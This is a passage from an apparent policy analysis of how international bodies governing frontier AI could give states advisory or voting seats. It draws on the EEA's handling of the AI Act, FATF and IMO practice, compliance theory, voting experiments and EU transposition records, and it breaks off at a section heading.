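The three countries have to agree among themselves, so each has a veto in the Joint Committee. If the two sides can't agree on a law, they have six months, or until the law takes effect in the EU if that is later, to find another solution, such as accepting that existing national rules achieve the same thing. If they find none, the part of the agreement that the law affects is provisionally suspended, normally after another six months, unless the Joint Committee decides otherwise. Companies in all three countries could then lose some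 of their access to the EU's market, even if only one government had refused.

Norway came closest to testing this in 2011, when its government announced that it would reject an EU directive opening postal services to more competition. A new government dropped the objection in 2013, before any suspension. The three can therefore refuse a law, while FATF regional bodies have no comparable right to refuse a standard, but the main use of that right is to give the EU a reason to negotiate.

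Delay is much more common than refusal. For example, an EU regulation on financial benchmarks took effect in the EU in January 2026, but in July it was still pending before the Joint Committee, with a reservation for the Norwegian parliament's consent (Norwegian government, 2026).

### The AI Act and the AI Board

The EU's AI Act has followed the same path more slowly. Norway sent the Commission a national position during the public consultation in 2021, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. In an assessment from December 2024, published as Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian ministry concluded that the Act belonged in the EEA Agreement and that Norway could change it only through adaptations negotiated with the EU.

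One of these adaptations concerns frontier AI. The Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. If Norway copied that provision, an EU institution would gain authority over companies in a country with no vote in the EU. In other fields, the EEA often gives such powers to a separate authority that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein set up to monitor their compliance. That authority would need its own experts or the Commission's help to examine a frontier model as well as the Commission can.

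The Act did not yet apply in Norway in autumn 2026. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported in August that talks with the EU were continuing and that the government hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. On 30 October the government opened a consultation on the EU's latest amendments, but that changed no Norwegian rule (Teige, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, 2026). A ban on AI that interprets employees' emotions, in force in the EU since February 2025, had not yet taken effect in Norway in October 2026, according to Funderud's *Nye KI-regler* (2026). Iceland and Liechtenstein were waiting for the same Joint Committee decision as Norway.

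Norwegian companies already have to follow the Act for systems that people use in the EU, so the government's lack of a vote matters even before the Act binds Norway.

The Act also created a European Artificial Intelligence Board, with one representative from each of the 27 EU states, one of whom chairs it. The EU's data protection supervisor attends as an observer, and the Commission's AI Office attends without a vote and runs the secretariat. The Board can invite others, so Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can take part, but they have no vote.

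The Board mainly advises the Commission and the national authorities, so a vote there would be worth less than one on the councils described earlier, and an EEA state that spoke there would mainly be helping to shape advice. The Commission has other advisers too, including an Advisory Forum for the Act that it set up on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026).

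When the AI Act enters the EEA Agreement, the three states may get a more secure place. The EU's data protection law offers a precedent. Under the 2018 decision that brought it into the EEA, the three states' regulators take part in the European Data Protection Board with the same rights as the others, except that they cannot vote or stand for chair. The Board records their positions separately, so they can show their parliaments what position they took, much as an outvoted EU regulator can point to its vote.

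### Bound, not bound, or represented by someone else

Lacking a vote has different consequences depending on whether the rule applies to the state and whether anyone else votes on its behalf.

The representation gap is widest for advisory members that are bound by rules they cannot vote on. The Holy See, for example, is a party to the International Health Regulations but only an observer at the WHO. Norway is in a similar position once an EU law has entered the EEA Agreement, though by then it has consented to the law's inclusion in the Joint Committee.

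Other advisory members are not bound. The European Commission attends the IMO, but the IMO's shipping treaties bind only the states that have joined them. Norway is likewise not bound by the AI Act as long as the Act stays outside the EEA Agreement. The FATF's regional bodies are a borderline case. They have no legal duty to apply the FATF's standards, but their member countries have promised to do so and may face consequences if they do not.

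Third, a state can be represented through another member's seat. The Gulf Co-operation Council is a full member of the FATF, so Kuwait and Qatar share in a voting member's position without seats of their own. Poland had no FATF seat on the 2019 list, but it belongs to the EU, whose Commission is a full member, and to a regional Council of Europe body that is an associate member. This gives Poland two formal channels, but neither has to present Poland's view if the other countries it represents disagree.

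The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide which of these positions they meant before promising a region "participation". If the African Union had a voting seat, it would represent its 55 members in votes. If it had an advisory seat and each African state had to apply the standards, those states would be bound by rules on which they could only advise.

### When a region's members disagree

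Suppose ten countries share one advisory seat, and seven want a low capability level in the example rule while three that host data centres want a high one. The region's own rules mostly determine whether its delegate presents the majority's view, reports the split or keeps quiet. ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, so the three could probably keep it from taking a position. The African Union's assembly can decide by two-thirds if consensus fails, so seven of the ten would be enough to adopt one.

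Where the EU alone has the power to act on a subject, a member state may not put forward its own position in an international organisation, even one that the EU cannot join. Greece submitted its own proposal on ship security to the IMO, and in 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law. The Commission, an observer at the IMO with no vote, could therefore restrain Greece, a full voting member.

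Where EU member states keep their own powers, their disagreements become public. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) describes the negotiations on the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce books for blind people. Britain, then in the EU, was an early supporter, while the Commission and several northern European countries with large publishing industries were early opponents. In 2019 Italy proposed a WHO resolution on transparency in medicine prices, which Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Britain at first opposed. Germany, Hungary and Britain stayed out of the final consensus. If the EU had held a single seat, these disagreements would have been hidden or never voiced.

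A split within a region can also matter more or less depending on how many votes its delegate casts. According to Schouten and colleagues, none of the EU's states has joined the Marrakesh Treaty individually, so they attend its assembly as observers and the EU has a single vote. A newer treaty on industrial designs lets the EU cast one vote for every member state that has joined, including those that don't attend. States in the minority within the EU then lose the internal decision and also have their votes cast for the majority's position.

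A regional organization can speak for its members more easily than it can answer for their compliance. The EU can promise to carry out the Marrakesh Treaty because it can bind its member states by law and take them to court. ASEAN and the African Union have no comparable power over AI. If ASEAN promised that every frontier model in the region would be tested and one member ignored the promise, an AI body could not usefully hold anyone responsible unless that member had made the promise itself.

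The FATF avoids the problem by separating the two roles. Member countries promise to carry out the standards and accept evaluation, while member regional organisations promise only to endorse the standards and promote their use among their states. Evaluators therefore examine Kuwait, not the Gulf Co-operation Council. This makes it clear who is responsible for compliance, but that government may have had only an indirect part in making the rule.

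Under the UN's law of the sea convention, an international organisation that joins must declare which subjects its members have given it power over. Other parties can ask whether the organisation or its member states are responsible for a particular matter. If the answer is contradictory or doesn't come within a reasonable time, the organisation and the states concerned are jointly liable. An AI treaty could use this rule for the EU, where the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models but national governments still control matters such as defence. The rule would do little for a regional organisation whose members have not transferred any relevant powers to it.

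### Is advisory status a good bargain?

The usual argument for limiting votes is that it speeds up decisions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a core group of countries handle the governance of advanced AI, while a wider group discusses AI's benefits and its effects on society. Countries could qualify for the core through their AI capabilities, the developers in their jurisdiction, their experts or their regulations. Leading companies would also join the core, as observers if membership were limited to states. The memo is about summits that issue declarations, so it does not settle who should vote on binding rules.

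Advisory seats let a standards body hear from regional members without giving each one a veto. Consulting them slows decisions somewhat, because drafters have to circulate papers and listen to comments, but no advisory member can block the result. This could matter a lot because thresholds may need to change several times a year.

Secrecy is a more doubtful reason for denying regional members a vote, because a body can keep secrets without taking votes away. A test for dangerous capabilities may contain details that would help an attacker, and every extra delegation adds a possible leak. But an AI body could restrict the test questions to a few cleared experts and still let all delegations see and vote on the threshold. The FATF gives its regional bodies confidential documents and seats in closed sessions but no part in the decision, whereas a rule based only on secrecy would limit their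 access to information and let them vote.

The case for advisory seats is most persuasive for states that have no AI safety institute and few specialists. A seat gives them an easy way to learn how the standards work before taking on duties. The FATF's regional bodies can get training from its secretariat, and their countries can supply assessors for evaluations of other countries. Advisory members could also tell the drafters things that no developer would, as when a health ministry is worried about an AI agent in its records. The arrangement works as a stage on the way to a vote, but without a route to full membership, a country could build up the expertise and remain an adviser indefinitely.

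Critics can reply that advisory members have the least influence when they need it most, which is when the drafters know that a rule will burden other countries and want it anyway. A good speech may be enough to correct the text if the drafters have overlooked a fact, but it will not change their interests. A voting member can then trade its support for a concession, while an advisory member can withhold only its cooperation after the rule has passed.

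Advisory members also have no right to a reply, which weakens their position further. A council can receive a member's comments, leave the text unchanged and never explain why. The member cannot tell whether the drafters thought its argument was wrong, found it inconvenient or did not read it. It therefore has little to show a parliament that asks why the country should comply.

Defenders of advisory status fairly point out that in the many bodies that rarely vote, a respected adviser may shape more of the text than a voting member that sends no experts. Hong Kong's place at the IMO supports this. But Hong Kong brings a large fleet and decades of experience, and most countries that would be advisory members of a frontier AI body have no comparable strength in AI. The voting members could manage without these countries' advice, but not always without their territory, because a developer might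 put its next data centre there.

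## Why a state without a vote might comply less

Suppose an advisory member has accepted the example rule on testing before release, and a foreign developer then builds a large data centre there. To comply, the government has to pass a law, hire people who can judge whether an outside evaluation was sound, and hold back a release over the developer's objections. The government had no vote on any of these duties. Scholars have four main explanations for why states keep or break such promises, and they disagree about how much the lack of a vote would matter.

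### Legitimacy, management, enforcement and selection

Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, argued in 1990 that states feel drawn to comply with a rule when they think it was made through the right process, even if nobody would punish a breach. Tom Tyler, a psychologist, argued similarly that individuals obey laws partly because they regard the authority behind them as legitimate. Research on procedural justice found that people tend to judge an outcome as fairer when they had a chance to speak before the decision. If governments react the same way, an advisory member will comply less than a voting one, but a serious hearing could partly reduce the difference.

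Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments often break treaties without deciding to, usually because the wording is unclear, they lack staff or money, or social or economic conditions change in ways they can't control. Negotiating a treaty prepares a government to carry it out. Before the talks on the ozone convention, the US State Department drafted a position, and nine other bodies, including the Department of Energy and NASA, cleared it. An advisory member has less reason to conduct such a review, so its energy ministry might not read the example rule until the data centre is already running.

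Drafters also lose information when they don't hear from a state. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) suggests working groups on how AI standards would function in places with limited internet access. A test that needs a constant fast connection to an evaluator abroad might be impossible to run there, and a local official could have pointed this out. The official would have needed only a chance to speak and drafters who listened. On this account, an advisory member that receives clear rules, training and money should comply about as well as a voting member.

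In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states comply so often because most treaties require little of them. They compare treaties to the music that school orchestras choose. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may play no more wrong notes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. They call a treaty *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argue that deep treaties need strong punishments.

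Downs and his co-authors model two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even a threat to retaliate forever can protect a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern would apply to any rule that becomes more tempting to break as it becomes stricter.

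If states decide whether to comply based on incentives, a vote gives them no direct reason to obey. It may still matter indirectly, because a voting member can bargain for a rule that requires less of it. An advisory member may have to accept a rule that suits the voters and requires a larger change at home. Giving the advisory member a vote could then improve compliance partly by weakening the rule. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centre could comply perfectly with the example rule because the rule would require almost nothing of it.

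The selection explanation is that the states that join may already be the ones likely to comply. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found in 2000 that IMF members that had promised not to restrict certain international payments mostly kept the promise. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that these countries already differed from the rest in ways that made them likely to comply without the promise. Correcting for this removed much of the promise's apparent effect, although Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that some of it remained under another statistical method.

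The same problem would affect any comparison of voting and advisory members. If the governments that signed the Finnish-Norwegian call became the voting members of an AI body, they would probably comply better than the others because they had already asked for controls. An opt-out procedure could also lower average compliance, because it binds reluctant governments that would never have ratified the rule.

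| Explanation | Why states comply | Why an advisory member might comply less | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | They think the process was fair | It had too little say | A vote, or a serious hearing |
| Management | They understand the rule and can carry it out | The drafters missed its circumstances, or it lacks staff | Information, money and training |
| Enforcement | A breach would cost more than it gains | The rule demands more of it than of the voters | Penalties or compensation |
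| Selection | Willing states are the ones that join | It was less willing from the start | A vote would not, by itself |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Simmons noted in an earlier review that scholars who emphasise shared norms hardly rule out coercion. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. They ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

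### Experiments on rules that people choose

Experimenters can impose a rule on some groups and let others vote on the same rule, which no treaty allows. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, did this with 102 students in Switzerland. The students played in groups of three. Each received 20 points and decided how many to put into a shared fund. Every point in the fund gave half a point to each of the three players, so the group gained from every contribution, but the contributor got back only half. A player who kept all 20 points therefore ended up 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 points better off than if they had contributed them all.

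The rule required everyone to contribute all 20 points. In the mild version, a player who broke it was fined 4 points but still gained overall. In the severe version, the fine was 14 points, enough to remove that gain. The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 students and let the other 60 decide on them by majority vote. The table shows the average contribution as a share of the maximum.

| | Imposed | Accepted by vote | Rejected by vote |
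|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fine | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe fine | 93% | 96% | 15% |

Students in the first group contributed 30% without any rule, so imposing the mild fine barely helped. The mild fine worked much better when students had voted for it, while the severe fine worked almost equally well whether they had voted for it or had it imposed. The journal version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), reports the same pattern for the mild fine.

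The researchers think votes signalled how much a player would contribute. When neither of the other two players had voted for the mild fine, students expected them to contribute about a quarter of their points. When both had voted for it, students expected about 95%. Students who expected more from others also contributed more themselves.

Selection is again a problem in such experiments, since groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University in groups of four, and in each round paired every student with another member of the group. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who did not earned 40 each. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the other got 60.

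After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would cut the reward for cheating a cooperative partner from 60 points to 48, so that cheating one earned less than cooperating. Cooperation was still risky, because it was the better choice only if a player was about 94% sure that the partner would cooperate. The computer then randomly counted or overrode each group's votes, and the students learned which had happened. Dal Bó and his co-authors could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

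In the next round, 72% of students cooperated where the group had chosen the fine and 50% where the computer had imposed it. Among students who had voted for the fine, the figures were 82% and 58%. Cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 4 of these points to differences in the kind of people in each group, 36 to the fine itself, and the remaining 14 to the group having chosen it.

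The two experiments had different results for people who lost a vote. In the Swiss experiment, students who had opposed the mild fine contributed 68% once it passed, slightly more than its supporters. At Brown, opponents at first cooperated about as often when their group had chosen the fine (41%) as when the computer had (42%). They cooperated more under a fine chosen by their group for a few rounds in the middle, partly because they had met cooperative supporters, but the difference then faded. So it is unclear whether a state would comply better with a rule after voting against it than after having no vote.

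### When choosing the rule made no difference

Other experiments found little or no benefit from choosing a rule. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, asked students to add up two-digit numbers. Some groups voted on whether to receive a fixed sum or payment for each correct answer, and a computer chose for the others. Voting for payment per answer did not raise the number of correct answers. The same working paper confirmed the earlier result from Brown with a new statistical method, which suggests that the effect depends on the situation. In the adding task, nobody's pay depended on anyone else's work, so students did not need to guess what others would do.

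Martinsson, Persson and Wang tested minimum contributions to a shared fund. Whether the experimenters imposed the minimum or the players chose it made little difference. The minimum mainly raised low contributions to the required level, much as the severe fine did in Switzerland.

Together, these results suggest that a vote helps most when penalties are weak and each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. Countries with rival frontier developers are in roughly that position, because international penalties are often weak and each country would find it easier to make its companies test their models if it expected the others to do the same. An advisory member with no developer of its own is more like the students adding numbers. Hiring inspectors costs it the same whatever other governments do, so the experiments give less reason to think a vote would make it try harder.

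In these experiments, either everyone in a group had a vote that counted or nobody did, so none of them tested the position of an advisory member, which must follow rules that only others vote on. If votes work mainly as signals of intent to comply, an advisory member would still learn from the result that the voting members intend to comply. But the voting members would get no such signal from the advisory member, and might trust it less. It could reduce this problem by publicly declaring its support, although a declaration that cannot affect the outcome may be less convincing than a vote.

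### From students to governments

Findings about individuals most plausibly apply to governments through domestic politics, where public opinion and parliaments influence whether a government accepts a rule and pays to enforce it. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg varied what people in four countries read about the procedures and results of international organisations that deal with the economy, security and the climate. Both affected how legitimate people thought the organisations were, so people did not value fair procedures only as a sign of good results.

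In later survey experiments, published in 2021, Dellmuth and Tallberg tested how messages from political leaders and organisations changed the opinions of almost 10,000 people in three countries. Criticism had more effect than praise, and national governments had more influence than the international organisations. A government that resented its lack of a vote could therefore probably turn its public against an AI standard more easily than the AI body could win people back. But these surveys measured opinions, and a public that dislikes a rule may still tolerate it if it is not much of a burden to follow.

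The argument that a state without a vote might comply less is stronger when its parliament must ratify the rule. A minister who had voted for the rule could at least tell parliament what the country had gained in the negotiations, while an advisory member's minister may have few gains to report.

Even so, a vote does not guarantee support at home. The United States had a vote in the World Health Assembly that adopted the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, and still rejected them after a change of government. In a laboratory experiment, the same person votes for a rule and decides minutes later whether to follow it, whereas in a state a diplomat votes, a parliament may legislate years later, and an inspector enforces the rule.

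Chayes and Chayes expect officials to follow a rule mostly out of routine once it is in force. An official who wants to break it openly has to persuade colleagues. This would limit how much the lack of a vote reduces compliance, at least in countries with a working bureaucracy. Their argument is weaker for a government with no experience of frontier AI, because such a government has no routine for testing models.

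The laboratory groups were also tiny, and all their members faced the same payoffs. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman accept that unequal payoffs could have changed their results, and they think their findings may be most useful for small settings such as villages and firms. The stakes in frontier AI are very unequal, since a test that delays an American company's main product might have no effect on a country without developers. The students also couldn't leave their group or dispute what a rule meant, as states can, and they paid their fines automatically.

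A vote could matter more among states than among the students, who acted anonymously and would not meet again as a group after the session. Governments usually vote publicly, in front of others they will negotiate with for decades, so their votes commit them more strongly than a student's secret vote does.

Field evidence is consistent with this but has the selection problem that the Brown experiment avoided. Tyran and Feld cite Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation systems in India. Farmers who said that most farmers had helped make the water rules had a better opinion of the rules and of their neighbours' compliance, and their systems were in better repair. Taking part may have made the farmers more careful, or villages that already worked well together may have been more likely to consult everyone.

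### The cost to late-developing countries

For AI, the argument that states without a say might comply less usually starts from costs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes this argument most directly. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, released the report at its summit in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025 (China Daily, 2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and its contributors included experts from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

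According to the report, developing countries "often passively bear heavy compliance burdens" but have hardly any influence on decisions. Rich countries write the first standards and evaluation systems, which raises the cost of complying for everyone who comes later. Some major countries can dominate an agenda or abandon it, since nothing holds them to their promises. The report warns that unfair procedures could cause a crisis of trust, which is similar to Franck's argument about legitimacy.

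The World Internet Conference supports this mainly by counting who took part. It repeats the UN advisory body's finding that 118 states were absent from seven AI initiatives. It adds an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. Signing is a poor measure of influence, because a government can sign a text it did not help write or refuse to sign one it did. Voluntary declarations also give states little to comply with.

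The report's most concrete cost figure is that graphics processors and similar equipment are often 10 to 30 times as expensive for African countries as for developed ones, relative to income per head. This shows how hard it is to build AI in Africa, but it is weak evidence of the cost of following a safety standard, which depends more on specialists, laboratories and paperwork. The report contains no estimate of what any standard costs a developing country, and no comparison of compliance between states with and without a say.

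*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, reports that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and that the continent accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. It warns of "governance dependency", in which rules from elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities or vulnerabilities. The study mainly argues that these rules will fit African countries badly, and its figures don't show whether countries absent from the network comply less.

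The claim about costs is still plausible for some duties. A country of one million people may need almost as many specialists to check an evaluation as a country of fifty million, so the cost per person would be far higher. Under the example rule, most developing countries would have little to check at first, but the work could grow quickly if developers moved data centres there or the body extended the rule to companies that adapt existing models.

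The World Internet Conference proposes hearings on major decisions, duties that vary with a country's level of development, and regular assessments that affect a country's reputation for compliance. Hearings would address the complaint about legitimacy, and lighter duties would reduce the cost of complying. Lighter duties make sense for reports and staffing but would be risky for the test itself, because a developer could move its work to the country with the weakest test. The conference's report partly addresses this by making the leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. A host government would still need the means to check their work, or another public body would have to do it.

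## Compliance records of states bound by rules they did not vote on

Countries that lack a vote on international rules tend to be poorer than the countries that write them, and their governments employ fewer lawyers and inspectors. If they comply less, the cause could be the lack of a vote, a shortage of staff, or both.

A simple comparison of compliance rates can suggest that lacking a vote lowers compliance even when it has no effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 100 states have to apply the example rule on testing before release. Of the 50 voting members, 40 are rich and 10 are poor, while of the 50 advisory members, 10 are rich and 40 are poor. Rich states comply in 90% of cases and poor states in 50%, whether or not they vote. The voting members then comply in 82% of cases and the advisory members in 58%. This gap of 24 percentage points is due entirely to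 the different mix of rich and poor states in the two groups.

One could separate the two causes by comparing rich states that have a vote with rich states that do not, or by following the same state as it gains or loses a vote. The European single market comes fairly close to the first comparison. The records on money laundering, banking and aviation are harder to interpret.

### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

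Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are richer than most EU members and have capable administrations, but they have no vote on the EU laws they apply through the EEA Agreement. Their compliance is usually measured by the *transposition deficit*, the share of EU directives that a state has not reported fully turning into national law by the deadline. The European Commission calculates the deficit for the 27 EU members, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority uses the same measure to monitor the three non-members.

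In December 2025, the latest date with figures for both groups, the average deficit was 1.0% for the three and 1.1% for the EU, according to the European Commission. The three were late on 24 directives between them, an average of eight each out of 819. That is about one fewer per country than at the EU's rate.

Earlier comparisons were much less flattering to the three:

| | Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | EU average |
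|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| December 2024 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| December 2025 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| May 2026 | 0.9% | no figure |

The 2015 figures come from a report by the journalist Henriette Jacobsen, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Internal Market Scoreboard No. 35* (2015) gives the same average for the three states. Their deficit was then four times the EU's. Ten years later the difference had gone, although their voting rights had not changed. Any lasting effect of lacking a vote on this measure was too small to keep the three from catching up.

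The three also differ from one another. The Local's *Norway is the best at doing what the EU says* (2016) reported that Norway was at the top of the Authority's table in July 2016, while Iceland and Liechtenstein had the worst records. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Internal Market Scoreboard No 58* puts the deficit in May 2026 at 1.3% for Iceland, 0.7% for Norway and 0.6% for Liechtenstein. None of them has a vote, so voting rights can't explain why Iceland's deficit is about twice as high as the others'. Iceland's small size can't explain it either, because Liechtenstein has a lower deficit with only about a tenth of Iceland's population.

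National legal systems partly explain the difference for regulations, another type of EU law. Regulations become law in Liechtenstein automatically once the EEA Joint Committee has accepted them, whereas Iceland and Norway have to adopt a national measure for each. Iceland reduced its late regulations from 108 to 36 in half a year, but it still had 120 of the 157 open infringement cases in the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Binnenmarktanzeiger* (2026). Norway had 28 and Liechtenstein nine, the fewest of any country in the EEA.

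The three did clearly worse than the EU on one measure, the average delay of overdue directives. In December 2025 their average was 22 months, compared with 9.7 months in the EU. One long delay can change their average a lot because it covers so few directives. Norway had six overdue directives, one of them more than seven years late.

States that can vote on rules also miss deadlines for complying with them. In December 2025, Spain was late on 27 directives, Poland on 21 and Portugal on 20, and only 13 of the 27 EU members met their own target of 1%. Twenty-two member states then missed a June 2026 deadline for directives on equality bodies, the public offices that help victims of discrimination, according to ENIL's *The EU takes legal action against Member States*.

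Norway and Liechtenstein have better compliance records than the EU average, as one would expect if only wealth and administrative capacity mattered. Iceland does worse than one would expect on that basis, but its small civil service has to process thousands of laws.

### The laws that do not count as late

This comparison is flawed mainly because deadlines work differently for the two groups. An EU member is late as soon as it misses the date in the directive. Norway can only be late once the Joint Committee has added the law to the EEA Agreement and the law has taken effect there. For example, Norway is not late on any part of the AI Act, because the Act has not yet been added to the agreement.

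The EEA Joint Committee (2026) reported that, on 8 April 2026, 595 EU laws had passed their compliance date in the EU but had not yet been incorporated into the EEA Agreement. For 381 of them, the date had passed more than six months earlier. The May 2026 scoreboard covers 5,944 directives and regulations, so there was about one overdue law for every ten in force.

This backlog has lasted for years. According to the EEA Joint Committee (2025), it stood at 542 laws in November 2023 and 568 a year later. It was 615 in October 2025 and fell to 556 in June 2026, but the Norwegian government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* says that there will always be a backlog as long as Norway is outside the EU. The Liechtenstein-Institut (2018) found that adding a law took 330 days on average between 1994 and 2016, although the agreement provides for 180.

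Counting all these laws as breaches would be unfair, because the EU must also agree to each addition and sometimes repeals a law before the process ends. Many of the waiting laws are regulations, which apply in EU members without any national measure, so there is no comparable figure for EU members.

But some of the delays come from disagreements about the laws themselves. In May 2026 the two sides had not settled what to do about a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food, a 2014 directive on protecting bank deposits or a 2016 regulation on offshore helicopters. The transposition deficit therefore leaves out many of the laws that were hardest to accept.

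The EEA record is good evidence that rich states without a vote carry out rules about as reliably as voting states once they have accepted each rule. It is much weaker evidence about rules that bind a state automatically. Norway can negotiate, delay or refuse each EEA rule, but advisory members of an AI body would not have that opportunity if they had to apply every new threshold.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway face supervision much like that of EU members. In March 2026, the EFTA Court decided a case that the EFTA Surveillance Authority had brought against Norway for not implementing a regulation on the security of networks and information systems (*Judgment of the Court*, 2026). An AI body without inspectors or a court could not expect the same compliance from similar countries.

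### More votes, more breaches

The most useful study that controls for wealth and capacity is in Börzel's *Why Noncompliance* (2021). It covers the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before its eastern enlargement, from 1979 to 2012. Börzel counted the "reasoned opinions" each country received per year, which are formal letters in which the Commission explains why it thinks a state has broken EU law. Börzel then used a statistical model to relate these counts to each state's voting power in the Council, income per head, quality of bureaucracy and several other factors.

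States with more voting power received more reasoned opinions and those with better bureaucracies received fewer, while income per head made no significant difference. Italy had far more votes and money than Greece, but both had inefficient administrations and were among the worst at complying. Britain had about as many votes as Italy and France but a better bureaucracy, and it broke EU law less often.

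Börzel's explanation is that powerful states have the means to resist. Denmark and Portugal tended to give in soon after the Commission opened a case, while Italy, France and Germany often fought cases all the way to the EU's Court of Justice. Some powerful states also ignored the Court's rulings.

Every state in the sample had a vote, so this finding might not apply to states with none. Voting power in the Council also depends heavily on population, so the model can't fully separate a state's votes from its size. Börzel's earlier work found no effect from the size of the economy, but large states may still get into more disputes for reasons other than their voting power.

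Another result suggests that having a say over the rules may still help states comply. States whose citizens were more hostile to the EU, such as Denmark and Britain, received fewer reasoned opinions. Börzel argues that their governments could point to hostile voters during negotiations to obtain less demanding laws or exemptions, which made compliance easier. An advisory member of an AI body could give the same warning about its voters, but could not back it with a vote.

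### Countries that joined later

Ten Central and Eastern European countries joined the EU between 2004 and 2007. They had to adopt all existing EU law, which they had not voted on, and they were poorer than most of the older members. Many researchers expected them to comply badly.

The EU's newer members complied better on average than the older ones. In Börzel's data, Lithuania complied as well as Denmark, and Poland and the Czech Republic were close to Germany and Spain. In 2005 the Commission reported that the newer members were also putting single market directives into national law on time more often than the older members.

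Some of this compliance may have been only on paper. One group of researchers studied social policy directives in the new members and found that governments had copied EU rules into national law without enforcing them. A later comparison of 24 directives in four policy areas found that this problem was worse in the east than in the west only in social policy.

Wealth does not explain why these new EU members complied well, so their record counts against the idea that states resist rules they had no part in writing. But they had an unusually strong incentive, because they could not join the EU until they had adopted its laws. The EU also helped them build the administrations they needed. And they knew they would vote on later laws, whereas a permanent advisory member of an AI body would have no prospect of a vote. A better test would compare how well each new member followed the laws it inherited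 with how well it followed the laws it later voted on, since the same ministries handled both.

### States that voted and lost

If a vote mattered because it expressed consent, states should comply less with laws they voted against. Börzel's review found that some studies linked "no" votes and abstentions to more breaches, some linked them to fewer, and some found no significant effect.

König and Luetgert (2009) examined EU directives from 1986 to 2002 and found that states were more likely to miss the deadline when governments had disagreed during the negotiations. This may be because governments disagree more about demanding laws, which would cause delays anyway. A study of Austria from 2000 to 2008, *Member states’ opposition in the Council of the European Union*, attributes delays to domestic factors and not to Austria's opposition in the Council.

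An outvoted state can resist a binding rule long after the vote, as Germany did with one directive. In 1990 the Council adopted a law giving citizens access to environmental information, and Germany alone voted against it. German regional and local authorities feared a flood of requests. Germany missed the deadline, then applied the law incorrectly, and its resistance lasted almost ten years. Lack of staff is a poor explanation, because Germany had one of the most capable administrations in Europe.

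States with a vote have also broken more important rules. Börzel notes that hardly any EU member has always kept within the limits on debt and deficits, and that virtually all have broken EU rules on admitting refugees. Those states had voted on most of these rules or accepted them by treaty. Outside Europe, the United States rejected the 2024 health amendments after taking part in the assembly that adopted them.

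### Money laundering: laws on paper and in practice

In 2026 the FATF's network included 205 jurisdictions that had promised to carry out its standards, according to the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*. Fewer than a fifth are full members, and the rest take part through regional bodies. Assessors rate each country on *technical compliance* (whether its laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations) and *effectiveness* (whether the system works). A country with an excellent law on reporting suspicious payments can still score badly on effectiveness if its banks report none.

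Full members tend to score better on both. Most of them are also large or rich economies with established financial regulators, so, as in the invented example above, something other than membership may explain their higher scores. A fairer comparison would match members such as Brazil, India and South Africa with non-members of similar income and administrative quality.

A voting member of the FATF has little chance to protect itself from a poor rating. Assessors write the report, and the other members can overrule a rating only by consensus, without the vote of the country concerned, according to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. However, regional bodies run most evaluations of non-members, so members and non-members often have different examiners.

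The FATF published its first overall report on these results in April 2022. It put satisfactory technical compliance at 76%, up from 36% in 2012, but found much weaker results for effectiveness. According to a summary by Napier AI, a software company, the report drew on evaluations of 120 jurisdictions and criticised a "tick box" approach to passing laws. Its figures combine members and non-members, so they can't show whether having a vote affects compliance. A lack of capacity could by itself produce the gap between technical compliance and effectiveness, because passing a law takes fewer resources than training investigators. Governments that wanted a better rating without changing much would also produce this gap.

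### Who ends up on the grey list

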